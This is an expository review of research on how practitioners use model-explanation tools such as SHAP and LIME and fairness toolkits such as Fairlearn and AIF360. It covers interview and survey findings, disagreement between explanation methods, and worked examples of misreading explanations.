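Two early studies describe interpretability work before most companies had a routine for it. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with about 50 people at about 30 organizations. Around 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use interpretability tools, and they described what they hoped to get from such tools. The rest described how organizations already used explanations. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) draws on interviews with 22 people, mostly data scientists or machine-learning engineers, at 20 companies. The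 interviews averaged 52 minutes.

Both samples overrepresent people who already cared about the subject. Hong and colleagues started with acquaintances who had experience of interpretability problems and asked them to suggest others. The studies are therefore better evidence of the range of uses than of how common each one is.

### Debugging models and generating hypotheses

Bhatt and colleagues found that most people who looked at explanations were engineers and data scientists checking their own models before release. They usually wanted to know which features mattered for a single prediction, and most often used Shapley values to find out.

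One company in the study analyzed video of drivers' faces. Its engineers used heat maps and found that a model meant to detect raised cheeks was relying on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. Accuracy alone might not have exposed this, since the two movements usually occur together. But the engineers could only review the maps one video at a time, and the company found no useful way to combine them across 100 million frames.

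The practitioners Hong and colleagues interviewed also debugged by collecting test cases where they knew how the model should behave, often with help from subject experts. Many had tried SHAP or LIME to find out why a model got a case wrong, but they were generally uneasy about both. A data scientist in banking called LIME "highly volatile" because its results changed with the random seed and the choice of features. The same person found SHAP consistent, but added, "I'm not saying that's good enough." That caution is sensible, because a consistent method will show the same misleading spike every time it runs on corrupted data.

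Sometimes the fault was outside the model. One interviewee described a bug that arose when a colleague reused the parameters from a previous version. Explaining individual predictions is a slow way to find such a mistake, and several people wanted better tools for comparing model versions and tracing faults through the surrounding software.

Other practitioners built models mainly to get ideas about the world. One modeled surgeons' performance to see which features drove it. Another wanted to know which parts of a social media service were associated with users coming back. A consultant said the most important features were usually obvious, and that anything new tended to appear around fifth or sixth in the importance ranking.

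An engineer in manufacturing hoped a model could reveal why an oil pump had failed, so the company could prevent another failure. Feature importance can suggest a possible cause for the engineers to test on the pump, but it can't establish that cause.

### Persuading colleagues and satisfying regulators

Many of Hong and colleagues' interviewees put persuading other people to trust a model ahead of understanding it themselves. The banker who distrusted LIME had spent years giving auditors and compliance staff plots and other information that they could pass on to their superiors. As the auditors and compliance staff came to trust the work, they gave the banker's team more freedom to choose models and asked for less monitoring.

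This is a good outcome if the auditors understood the plots, but a few interviewees implied that simply including an explanation reassured people because it signaled "due diligence." In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people who saw scrambled plots rated a model about as ready to deploy as people who saw correct ones did, so this reassurance may have little to do with what the plots show. Executives can also want explanations for appearance's sake. Some of Bhatt and colleagues' interviewees worked where senior managers promoted explainability to meet the company's AI principles, and it sometimes became a formality.

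Banks had firmer reasons to explain their models because the models had to pass an internal audit, and data scientists hoped explanations would help show that a model was sound. At one major bank, before the model was built, data scientists and compliance staff wrote a paper explaining what each feature meant and why using it would not break the law.

Banks also had to justify rejected loans. Sales representatives could be even more curious about the reasons than customers were, because they wanted to turn refusals into approvals. Unlike SHAP values, counterfactual explanations identify a change that would reverse the decision, such as the applicant earning $5,000 more. Several organizations were interested in these explanations, but the software could suggest impossible changes.

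In 2019, few organizations showed explanations to the people affected by a model. Explanations often conflicted with experts' understanding, some took too long to compute, and some could have revealed private information about the training data.

### When explanation methods disagree

Practitioners who use several explanation methods can get conflicting answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who regularly used SHAP, LIME or similar methods. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often run into disagreements between methods.

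Nearly all of the practitioners thought the raw numbers from different interpretability methods were not comparable. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures for comparing methods.

An invented example shows how the measures work. Suppose a lender calculates a risk score, apart from a constant, as

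score = 4 × late payments + 3 × open loans − 2 × years in job + 1 × recent credit applications

LIME fits a linear model to cases near the applicant and reports its coefficients. The model being explained is already linear, so the simplest form of LIME, which doesn't rescale the features, returns the coefficients in the formula. If the features are unrelated, SHAP multiplies each coefficient by how far the applicant is from the average for that feature. The ranks in the table ignore plus and minus signs.

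| Feature | Applicant | Average | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1 | 0.5 | +4 (1st) | +2 (4th) |
| Open loans | 1 | 3 | +3 (2nd) | −6 (2nd) |
| Years in job | 12 | 7 | −2 (3rd) | −10 (1st) |
| Recent credit applications | 6 | 1 | +1 (4th) | +5 (3rd) |

The first four measures compare only the top k features in each list, here the top three. The other two compare any set of features the user chooses, here all four.

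| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both top lists, divided by k | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Features in both top lists at the same rank, divided by k | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Features in both top lists with the same sign, divided by k | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Features in both top lists with the same rank and sign, divided by k | 0 |
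| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient, from 1 (same order) to −1 (reverse order) | −0.4 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order | 2/6 |

Both explanations are correct, although they look incompatible. LIME's figures show how much the score would change with one more late payment, loan, year or application. SHAP's figures show how this applicant's values move the score away from the average. LIME gives loans +3 because one more would raise the applicant's risk score by 3. SHAP gives them −6 because the applicant has two fewer loans than average, which lowers the score by 6. The practitioner only needs to decide which of these facts is relevant.

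Krishna and colleagues' results suggest that many real disagreements are of this kind. They applied six methods to models of criminal defendants, loan applicants, news stories and photographs. Four of the methods use gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes with each feature. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad give the slope itself, while Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients also use the feature's value. On the defendant data, methods of the same type agreed strongly with each other, and methods of different types disagreed strongly. This was true even for logistic regression, a simple model, so complexity can't be the only cause. Krishna and colleagues suspect that complexity increases disagreement, because disagreement was similar or stronger for neural networks.

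Disagreement varied greatly with the data. For news stories, the methods usually put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words at the same rank. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored patches of the image. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of the measures also need a baseline. For the defendants, the researchers compared the top five of only seven features. Any two lists of five must then share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and two random rankings would average 0.71. Practitioners who use this measure need to calculate the score expected by chance to interpret a high one.

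*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods disagree less about them. This could spare practitioners some confusion, but two methods can agree without identifying what matters for the decision at hand.

### How practitioners choose between conflicting explanations

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, 12 of them from industry, pairs of explanations for the same prediction about a defendant. Participants who thought the explanations disagreed then said which one, if either, they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient × Input in only 7%.

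Their reasons fell into three main groups. In 33% of cases, they preferred one method in general, for example because it was newer or had a better theory behind it. In 32%, one explanation matched their intuition better. In 23%, they said LIME and SHAP were the right methods for tabular data, which doesn't help when those two disagree.

Relying on intuition is risky when the purpose is to find faults, because an accurate explanation of a model that has learned something strange will look odd, while an inaccurate one may look sensible. One participant did better, noticing that Gradient × Input gave weight only to age and race and suggesting that the data might be biased. That is a good reason to investigate the model, whichever explanation the participant preferred.

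Bhatt and colleagues found that organizations generally relied on experts' intuition to judge whether an explanation was correct. One firm that helped banks assess credit risk favored Shapley values partly because LIME's explanations did not match what people expected.

The best-known figure from Krishna and colleagues' study is that 86% of responses described either an arbitrary rule for resolving disagreements between explanations or no way to resolve them. The figure comes from 14 people who said they had encountered such disagreements at work. Seven had personal rules, such as choosing the method that was easiest to implement or had the best documentation, and five had no way to decide. The other two suggested measuring how faithfully each explanation reflected the model. With only 14 responses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 98%, and some of the 14 may have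 been academics. The result suggests that many people lacked a good method, but it doesn't show that 86% of practitioners did.

### Misunderstandings that interviews can miss

Interviews record what people say they do, so they seldom reveal misreadings that the speaker hasn't noticed. Published interviews contain some possible examples, though. According to Krishna and colleagues, interviewees explained that SHAP values "sum to the probability of the predicted class." That is true only if one also adds the average prediction. The interviewees may have been speaking loosely or may have misunderstood the values.

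The firm working on credit risk converted SHAP values into percentages, producing statements such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age." It calculated the percentages from the absolute size of each value. If one feature raised a prediction by 0.30 and another lowered it by 0.20, the percentages would be 60% and 40%, although the net change would be only 0.10. The firm also reported whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction, but a customer could still easily think that the percentages divide up the whole decision.

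Two of Hong and colleagues' interviewees in healthcare gave different impressions of how clinicians read explanations. One had worried that clinicians would mistake the listed features for causes, but had come to believe that they understood the difference. The other said physicians wanted to know which aspects of a patient they could change, which is a causal question they can't answer from an ordinary feature ranking. Both may have described their colleagues accurately, but their remarks aren't evidence of how a clinician would interpret a particular chart. Hong and colleagues recommended observing people at work as a next step.

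*From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) reports a study of 18 practitioners who worked with text at a large technology company. Their tasks varied, but they had nearly identical difficulties with interpretability methods, including framing the problem and working without standard practices across teams. After showing early design ideas to seven practitioners, the researchers concluded that self-described experts were "perpetual intermediates" who would benefit from regular help during their work. This fits with the later study by Naqvi and colleagues, in which an expert was unsure after a tutorial whether a SHAP value was a slope.

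### Explanation work becomes routine

A 2026 review by Deng and colleagues found that studies published before 2022 mostly described practitioners improvising explanations with little guidance, while many studies since 2023 have described planned, repeatable work, with company goals for transparency and internal audits. Designers and program managers often coordinate this work. Some practitioners said explanations got more support within their company once customers asked for them.

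The review cites the example of a study of German industry by Habiba and colleagues (2025), in which practitioners described formal requirements for explaining models. These came from regulation, clients, risk management and internal ethics policies. Practitioners also adapted SHAP and LIME output to show the features that mattered most to a particular audience. A shorter chart is easier to read, but it may leave out the fifth or sixth feature, where the consultant in 2020 expected to find something new. The remaining SHAP values also no longer account for the whole prediction.

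Better organized interpretability work has not ended misreading. Deng and colleagues list several studies from 2023 to 2025 in which practitioners misinterpreted interpretability tools or trusted them too much. The list includes the German study, which they also cite as an example of progress. It can be both because a company can require an explanation for every model without checking whether anyone understands it. Deng and colleagues also report that technical staff often lack training in presenting SHAP or LIME results to managers, designers and compliance officers, so a misunderstanding may begin when someone who read a chart correctly passes it on.

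The evidence for the trend comes mostly from comparing different people at different companies. More companies now employ specialists in responsible AI, and researchers who interview those specialists will hear about more formal processes, even if little has changed elsewhere. One study in the review did interview the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought companies had come to take AI ethics more seriously, but AI ethics is a much broader subject than interpretability.

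### Text and large language models

SHAP and LIME have remained popular for models that classify text. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people, about two thirds of them from industry, between December 2023 and September 2024. Eight used SHAP, seven used LIME, and six used gradient-based methods. Their projects included detecting hate speech, matching résumés to jobs, and deciding whether to accept insurance claims. These tasks suit SHAP and LIME because the model gives a probability, and the tools can remove words and record how that probability changes.

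Even so, 11 of the 15 said the methods were not sufficient for their purposes. A common complaint was that they couldn't tell whether an explanation was good, because they rarely had human-written explanations to compare it with. Some also struggled with poorly maintained packages. Others lacked knowledge of the subject. An engineer, for example, may not know whether a tool has highlighted the right words in a medical record. The sample is small, and only 15 of the roughly 94 experts whom the researchers approached took part.

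Large language models are harder to explain in this way. Interviewees told Dhaini and colleagues that the models' size and complexity made their usual methods infeasible. The computation needed rises quickly with the number of inputs. Krishna and colleagues could run all 2⁷ = 128 combinations of present and missing features for the defendant data, which has seven features. A news item of 44 words, about the average in their data, has nearly 18 trillion combinations, so they used a sample of 500. A long prompt to a large language model has far more words, and each run takes much more computation.

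A chatbot's answer also isn't a single number that SHAP can divide among the inputs. A practitioner could use SHAP to explain the probability of one word, but that may not show why the whole answer was bad. Dhaini and colleagues point out that many tasks don't need such a large model, and that a smaller one would let practitioners keep using established methods. This is practical for a hate-speech filter, but less so for an open-ended assistant. The researchers expected practitioners to move toward methods designed for large language models, but they did not test this in their interviews.

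Deng and colleagues found that most studies of practitioners up to August 2025 still concerned conventional predictive models. In the few that covered generative AI, staff such as designers and policy officers said they found it harder to understand than earlier systems.

Some practitioners now evaluate explanations that models write themselves. For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine people about this, including five research scientists at large technology companies. Those five said they almost always used automated judges, usually because they had no time to collect human ratings. An automated judge may be another language model that scores each explanation, for instance on whether it is factual.

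Interviewees found the scores hard to interpret, and one said, "if the score is aligned with my judgment, then I trust it." Participants applied much the same test to SHAP and LIME in 2022. Another interviewee usually read only a sample of the explanations and found this "not very satisfactory." Three of the nine interviewees had never evaluated explanations directly and drew on similar work, such as judging translations, so the findings are preliminary.

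Written explanations also differ from SHAP values because they are more output from the model, not a measurement of how the inputs affect that output. This matters for debugging because an explanation can be factually correct without describing how the model reached its answer. If a model writes that it identified a bird by its beak, a judge can confirm that the beak is visible in the photograph, but a practitioner would have to cover the beak and run the model again to find out whether it affected the answer.

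## Interviews and surveys on who uses fairness toolkits and who does not

The participants in the tutoring study used a fairness toolkit because researchers asked them to. Most evidence on whether practitioners use one in their own jobs, and on what stops those who don't, comes from interviews and surveys.

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018) was the first systematic study of what commercial product teams needed to make their systems fairer. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 teams at ten companies, who worked on products such as web search, chatbots, image captioning and tutoring software, and then surveyed 267 people who worked on machine-learning products. The study appeared in the same year as AIF360, so it mostly describes what teams wanted before they had a toolkit to try.

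The researchers sought out teams whose products had received press coverage for bias and asked them to pass on the interview invitation. The interviewees were probably unusually motivated, so the obstacles they described remain even when someone wants a fairer product.

### What product teams wanted

Most research on fairness algorithms treated the training data as fixed and changed the model or its outputs, but the interviewees' teams usually tried to improve the data first. An engineer working on automated essay scoring needed more high-scoring essays by African American students, which were rare in the data. The engineer wanted to know which schools to collect them from without paying to have every essay scored. A fairness metric can show that a model scores these students less accurately, but not which schools to collect essays from.

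Other teams changed the product. When one image captioning system kept labeling female doctors as nurses, the team replaced "doctor" and "nurse" with "healthcare professional," which did not require choosing a fairness metric or a mitigation method.

The survey skipped questions that didn't apply, so each percentage refers to a different number of people.

| Question | People asked (calculated) | Answer |
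|---|---|---|
| Has your team found potential fairness issues in its products? | 168 | 49% yes |
| If not, do you suspect that there are some? | 86 | 80% yes |
| How has your team tried to fix the issues it found? | 56 | 73% collected more training data |
| Does your team have fairness metrics? | 69 | 23% called this very or extremely accurate |
| Would tools for checking fairness without individual demographic data be useful? | 184 | 70% very or extremely |

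The last row is a serious problem for toolkits, because group metrics require knowing each person's group. Companies that make software for American schools, for example, usually can't collect students' race or sex because of school policies and privacy law. A few teams had tried using demographic figures for whole regions or organizations instead, but soon gave up. One interviewee pointed out that a school's overall demographics can mislead if only its gifted or remedial students use the product.

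Another team built a tool that guessed people's sex and ethnicity from their names and IP addresses, then decided against using it. Errors in such guesses can make a gap between groups look smaller than it is. In the earlier hiring example, the model selects 50 of 100 people in group A and 24 of 100 in group B. If the software guesses the wrong group for 20% of people, regardless of whether the model selected them, the people it labels A will be 80 from A and 20 from B. Their selection rate is 44.8%, compared with 29.2% for those it labels B, so the measured gap is 15.6 percentage points instead of 26.

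Teams also searched the research literature for metrics and often found none that suited their product. Most metrics dealt with allocating something limited, such as jobs or loans. Search engines and chatbots more often cause representational harms, which means they demean, stereotype or leave out a group. One search team found that the query "CEO" returned mostly pictures of white men. When it tested a more varied set of results, many users objected to the company "manipulating" what they saw. A metric could measure the change in the pictures, but the team would still have to decide whether to make it.

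### Difficulties with the toolkits themselves

In *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, Lee and Singh (2021) compared six toolkits with the needs practitioners expressed in focus groups, interviews and surveys. In *Towards Fairness in Practice*, Richardson, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2021) had practitioners review toolkit results and developed a rubric for evaluating toolkits.

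According to the 2026 review by Deng and colleagues, both studies found that people who wanted to use a toolkit often didn't understand how metrics such as disparate impact and equal opportunity differ. They also confused methods that act during training with methods that adjust the outputs afterwards. The toolkits of the time were slow to learn because they explained too little.

A team that confuses the methods could build a system around Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer when it has demographic data for testing but not for live applicants, and then find at deployment that the tool can't run without each applicant's demographic group.

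Practitioners, including those in Richardson and colleagues' study, also found that toolkits focused on a model's predictions and gave little help with exploring data or choosing features. Holstein's interviewees described the same mismatch. According to the review, standard fairness libraries were designed for classification, which is why several people in the tutoring study abandoned regression.

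Researchers often evaluate new tools in isolation, and the tools then fit poorly into how companies build and release models. Because Fairlearn resembles scikit-learn, it fits more easily into the work of a team with a single scikit-learn model. The resemblance helps less when a product combines several models and other components. Holstein and colleagues found that teams working on such products struggled to work out which part was causing the unfairness.

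### Time, incentives and responsibility

These practitioners lacked time for fairness work, and better software would not have fixed that. In the 2018 survey, 21% said their team prioritized fairness "a lot" or "a great deal," and 36% said "not at all." Interviewees often worked on fairness in their own time, and most said their organization didn't generally reward it. Their teams looked for security risks proactively but tended to learn of serious fairness problems from customers or the press.

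Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people whose jobs included work on fairness or responsible AI. Even in these jobs, the most common problems were a lack of accountability, poorly informed trade-offs with performance, and incentives that conflicted with the work. Decision-makers reacted only to outside pressure. In such a company, an engineer who delays a release to investigate a fairness gap that nobody has complained about may get no credit, even though the same work would become urgent after a newspaper story.

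Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where participants recommended giving veto power to people at several levels of a company. A toolkit can't provide that power, and measuring a gap changes little if the person who measured it can't hold back the product.

*Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2022), by Madaio, Egede and colleagues, examined how practitioners assess fairness. The review by Deng and colleagues cites it, along with similar studies, as evidence that motivated individuals improvised these assessments and took on work beyond their formal roles. Some felt they lacked the resources to do the work to their own standard. Under these conditions, practitioners can end up doing assessments for show.

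More than 120 of the 161 studies in the review mention that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. In two studies from 2024 and 2025, practitioners said unreasonable deadlines limited them to superficial checks for bias. Startups had even less capacity for this work because they were trying to survive, while large companies were more likely to have a team dedicated to it.

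Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners whose work spanned 23 countries. Practitioners often prioritized model performance, deadlines and unfinished features over fairness. Some at first confused fairness with accuracy. Participants also reported unclear definitions and limited support for metrics.

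Practitioners' confusion about the terminology is somewhat understandable, since Boufaied and colleagues use it inconsistently too. In their introduction, they treat demographic parity and statistical parity as two names for one criterion, which is the usual meaning. In their background section, they say that a model is highly unlikely to achieve both.

Interviews may overstate the organizational causes, since it is easier to tell a researcher that the company allowed no time than to admit not understanding a metric. In the observational studies, people deleted the sensitive attribute or calculated every available metric even though no manager was present. But organizational constraints and poor understanding also reinforce each other, because someone with only an afternoon for a fairness check is unlikely to spend it learning what the metrics mean.

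### What predicts adoption

Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024), in *From Expectation to Habit*, tried to measure which factors matter most. They surveyed 181 people in the software industry through Prolific in late August and September 2024, after a screening survey that favored those already familiar with fairness toolkits. Participants came from 15 countries, and about a quarter were software developers or programmers, 15% were project managers, and 14% were data analysts, data engineers or data scientists.

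The survey followed UTAUT2, a standard model of the factors that lead people to adopt technology. Respondents rated several statements about each factor on a seven-point scale and answered one question about how often they used fairness toolkits. The researchers combined the ratings into a score for each factor, then estimated how strongly each score was related to respondents' intention to use a toolkit and to their reported use, holding the other factors constant.

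| Factor | Coefficient for intention | Coefficient for reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting the toolkit to improve one's job performance | 0.465* | not tested directly |
| Habit | 0.323* | 0.543* (probably 0.453) |
| Resources and organizational support | 0.090 | 0.091 |
| Ease of use | 0.056 | not tested directly |
| Others' opinion that one should use it | 0.011 | not tested directly |
| Enjoyment | −0.067 | not tested directly |
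| Intention to use it | – | 0.161* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. The coefficient of 0.465 means that, other things being equal, people who scored one standard deviation higher on expected performance scored 0.465 standard deviations higher on intention. Together, the factors explained 63% of the variation in intention and 41% of the variation in reported use.

The published figure of 0.543 for habit doesn't fit the other numbers reported with it. The average across 10,000 resamples of the data was 0.455, and multiplying the test statistic by the standard deviation gives 0.451. The correct figure is probably 0.453, with two digits swapped in publication. Habit is still the strongest predictor of use, but this is close to a tautology, since people who use a toolkit automatically will report using it often. The result gives little guidance on how to turn non-users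 into users.

Voria and colleagues interpret expected performance as the expectation that a toolkit will reduce bias, and suggest that engineers may be acting out of ethical responsibility. But they define the factor as the belief that the tool will improve one's job performance. Someone who likes a toolkit because it produces a fairness report in five minutes could score as high as someone who cares about treating applicants fairly.

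They also conclude that practitioners don't regard organizational support as critical, which seems to contradict nearly every interview study. One possible explanation is that the screening tended to exclude people who lacked the time or help to learn about toolkits, or who found them too difficult. The statistical result is also uncertain. The p-value for the relationship between organizational support and reported use was 0.091. The researchers had predicted that support would increase use, and a one-sided test of that prediction would have halved the p-value to just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

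### Whether use has grown since 2022

According to the review by Deng and colleagues, studies before 2022 consistently found that practitioners had limited familiarity with toolkits such as Fairlearn and AIF360. They write that research since 2023 indicates that practitioners now use these tools in their daily work and adapt them. They also describe fairness testing as more established, with some companies checking for bias before training a model.

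Use must have grown since 2018, because AIF360 was new that year. The sharper contrast between the two periods depends on whom the researchers studied. The review cites five papers for the early lack of familiarity:

- One is the tutoring study, which looked specifically for people who had never used a fairness toolkit.
- Two are by Lee and Singh.
- One is about machine learning outside big technology companies.
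- One, judging by its title, is about telepsychiatry in urban India.

The five papers cited for the later period include one on how companies involve users in auditing algorithms, one on the emergence of AI ethics auditing, and one on practitioners who specialize in fairness. Auditors and fairness specialists would be more likely than ordinary data scientists to know the toolkits in any year.

In 2022, Balayn and colleagues found fairness toolkit users partly through the toolkits' own chat channels. Their sample can't be used to estimate how common toolkit use was, but it shows that finding users depends heavily on where researchers look.

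Deng and colleagues cite a survey by Voria and colleagues as evidence that fairness testing has become habitual for some developers, especially where organizations support learning about toolkits. But a single survey can't show a change over time, and this one recruited people for their familiarity with the topic. It also found no significant effect of organizational support.

Repeating a survey would be a better test. In the review, Oldfield (2024) comes closest. She compared her respondents' views with those in the 2018 survey and found that a larger share considered fairness important. But the samples and study designs differed, and the comparison measured views on fairness rather than toolkit use. The study that interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023 avoided those differences, but it covered AI ethics in general.

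Mim (2025), in *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering*, collected 14 fairness toolkits from earlier work and 48 more repositories from a keyword search on GitHub. Only 20 of the 62 were actively maintained, judging by recent activity such as code changes and resolved issues. This doesn't mean that use is falling, because practitioners may have settled on a few well-supported toolkits, and a finished library can be useful without frequent changes. But a company that adopts one of the other 42 may have to fix problems itself.

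Download counts would be a more direct sign of interest, but students download packages too, and an automated system may install the same package every time it tests a program. To measure a change in practice, researchers would need to ask similar samples of practitioners, some years apart, which toolkits they had used on a real product and what they had done with the results.

Reports that practitioners use fairness toolkits do not show that they use them correctly. The review that describes growing adoption also finds, across more than 120 papers, that even people assigned to responsible AI work often lack the expertise for it. It lists misunderstandings of fairness metrics in studies from 2021 to 2025. There is good evidence that some companies now use and adapt fairness toolkits, but it does not establish what share of practitioners use them, or how many of those users choose a suitable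 metric.

### Generative models

Fairlearn and AIF360 can still help when a generative model makes a simple decision. A company that asks a chatbot to accept or reject résumés can compare the acceptance rates of men and women, as it would for any classifier. Open-ended text is harder to assess because there are no such decisions to count, and it may be unclear which groups an answer affects.

Suppose a team tests a chatbot that writes job references. The team has it write 1,000 for men and 1,000 for women with otherwise identical details, then uses a second program to mark whether each reference praises the person's ability. If the second program marks 620 of the men's references and 540 of the women's, a toolkit will report a gap of eight percentage points. But the second program might recognize "brilliant" and miss "gifted." If the chatbot praised ability in 620 references for each sex,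 but used only "gifted" in 80 of the women's, the whole gap would come from the second program's errors, even though the toolkit calculated it correctly from the marks.

Chatbot teams had related problems in 2018. One person Holstein and colleagues interviewed wanted to simulate whole conversations and automatically find risky patterns, because whether a reply is offensive can depend on what came before it. Later studies in the 2026 review report similar needs, such as judging tone, emotional manipulation and false statements throughout a conversation.

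Researchers have published many tests for representational harms in language models. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 practitioners who evaluated systems built on these models. Half worked at big technology companies, and the others at AI startups, large companies outside the technology industry, or a nonprofit. They knew of a range of public data sets, benchmarks and tools, but no more than two participants used any one of them. Five said they hadn't been able to use any because none was useful enough for their purpose.

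Participants' first concern was whether a test measured what it was supposed to. One had examined a data set intended to reveal gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many examples merely contained words about gender. Others found mislabeled examples. Half were uncomfortable using public benchmarks because the developer might have trained the model on the same questions, in which case a good score could reflect memory instead of fair behavior.

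All 12 participants had rejected public tests that weren't specific enough to their product. A set of racial stereotypes collected from general conversation may be of little use for testing a workplace assistant, and stereotypes vary between cultures. Scores could also be hard to interpret. As one participant put it, "you end up with a number" and then have to decide when it becomes a problem. Several gave low priority to measuring harms they had no clear way to reduce. This saves time, but a company may never find out how common those harms are.

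Ten of the participants described creating their own tests, often from proprietary data. These tests can reflect the situations a product's users encounter, and the model's developer is less likely to have trained on them. But outsiders may be unable to check the tests or compare one company's results with another's.

Harvey and colleagues had a low response rate and say their interviews can't show how common these difficulties are. Some of the researchers had done this kind of evaluation and run into the same problems, which may have influenced what they asked. The interviews were between June and August 2024, and language models have improved greatly since then. A better model might produce fewer stereotypes, but it wouldn't make a public test more relevant to a particular product or show whether the developer had trained the model on that test.

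Companies also rely on people to find problems that their tests miss. The review by Deng and colleagues describes teams that bring in users for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) and others that keep internal databases of user-reported failures. These methods can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure, but they don't show how often those harms occur. A group that rarely uses the product will also file few reports, however badly the system treats it.

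Responsibility is harder to assign when one company develops a language model and another builds a product with it. The developer may have no access to the product's users or their demographic data, while the product company may know little about how the developer trained the model. If a hiring assistant writes worse summaries for one group of applicants, the developer may not be able to detect the problem, and the product company may not be able to fix it by retraining the model.

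## Evidence from published papers, code, forums and toolkit documentation

Published papers, code and online discussions record what people did with the tools when no researcher was observing them. This evidence doesn't depend on people's memory or their wish to make a good impression, and it can reveal mistakes they never noticed.

### SHAP values read as facts about customers

Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined how business researchers interpret SHAP and LIME. Wang and colleagues call it misuse to treat an explanation of a model as evidence about the real outcome, such as using large SHAP values for price to conclude that price affects whether customers actually leave.

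A 2026 revision reviews 181 papers that made substantial use of either tool. Of these, 150 came from searches of Web of Science and SSRN, a repository of working papers, and 56 came from leading business journals, with 25 in both groups. The revision classifies 42.5% of the papers as misusing the tools. The share was 16.1% in the leading journals, which implies about 54% among the other papers.

The overall figure isn't an estimate for business research as a whole, because the researchers took every suitable paper they found in the leading journals but stopped the wider search, which had returned over a thousand results, at 150 papers. The difference between the two groups is more informative, although it could reflect stricter reviewers, better-trained authors or both.

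A paper counted as misuse only if it met all four of these conditions:

- Its authors never limited their interpretation to the model or warned against applying it to the real world.
- They made a claim about the real outcome on the basis of SHAP or LIME.
- They drew advice for managers from the explanations.
- The misuse had a severity rating of 4.

The researchers labeled the papers themselves and also had GPT-5.2, a language model, label each one and quote evidence. They then reread the papers on which the labels differed, but don't report how many there were. The last condition refers to a severity of 4, but the scale in the instructions they gave GPT-5.2 only goes up to 3. Taken literally, no paper could have qualified. The 4 may be left over from an earlier scale, but it is unclear how serious a case had to be.

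The definition of a real-world claim is broad enough to include "X is associated with higher Y" when Y is the real outcome. An accurate model will usually have picked up some real associations, though, and a researcher can often confirm one with a simple count. Advising managers to act on the association goes much further than reporting it.

Most of these authors were academics, not practitioners. They had far more time than the data scientists who misread plots during a study session, so haste can't fully explain why people treat a description of a model as a description of the world.

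### How an accurate model can credit the wrong feature

Suppose an online shop wants to know why customers leave. Late parcels drive them away, and rural parcels are usually late.

| Parcel | Address | Customers | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | Rural | 480 | 384 |
| Late | Town | 20 | 16 |
| On time | Rural | 20 | 4 |
| On time | Town | 480 | 96 |

Eighty percent of customers with late parcels left, compared with 20% of those whose parcels were on time. Within each group, the share who left was the same wherever customers lived.

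But the shop doesn't know this exactly. It relies on couriers' records, which are wrong for 8% of customers in every row of the table. A customer's address is a better guide, since it matches the true lateness for 96% of them. A model that predicts every rural customer will leave and every town customer will stay is right about 776 of the 1,000 customers, while one that uses the couriers' records is right about 752. A practitioner choosing the more accurate model would pick the one based on addresses.

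If that model gives probabilities, it predicts a 77.6% chance of leaving for rural customers and 22.4% for the others. The average prediction is 50%, so the SHAP value of a rural address is +27.6 percentage points. The SHAP value of recorded lateness is zero under the interventional method, because the model doesn't use that column.

This correctly explains the model. But a manager who took it as an explanation of why customers leave would conclude that delivery times don't matter and might stop advertising in the countryside. On-time delivery would have reduced departures among the 480 rural customers with late parcels from 384 to about 96.

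### Tests with known answers

To test how well explanations match reality, Wang and colleagues generated 81 data sets in which they knew the true effect of every feature. They varied the number of features, the correlation between one pair of features, and the number of curved and interacting effects. They then trained the best model they could find on each data set and compared its explanations with the true effects in two ways.

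To test whether SHAP captured the direction of a feature's effect, the researchers changed that feature while holding the others fixed and checked whether its SHAP value moved the same way as the true outcome. To test strength, they ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP values in the trained model and compared this with the ranking from the true formula. They tested LIME in a similar way.

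SHAP and LIME both did well on average, but much worse on some data sets. In the worst cases, the correlation between SHAP's ranking and the true ranking fell to about 0.5, and LIME got the direction right only about half the time, no better than chance. With real data, a practitioner doesn't have the true formula, and so can't tell directly whether a data set is one where the tools do badly.

More accurate models generally had better explanations. When accuracy was five percentage points higher, SHAP's direction score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.104 higher on average. But high accuracy did not guarantee good explanations. The researchers compared the ten best models for each data set, all within three percentage points of each other in accuracy. In one data set, the same feature ranked first in one model and 11th out of 20 in another. Statisticians call such differences between similarly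 accurate models the Rashomon effect.

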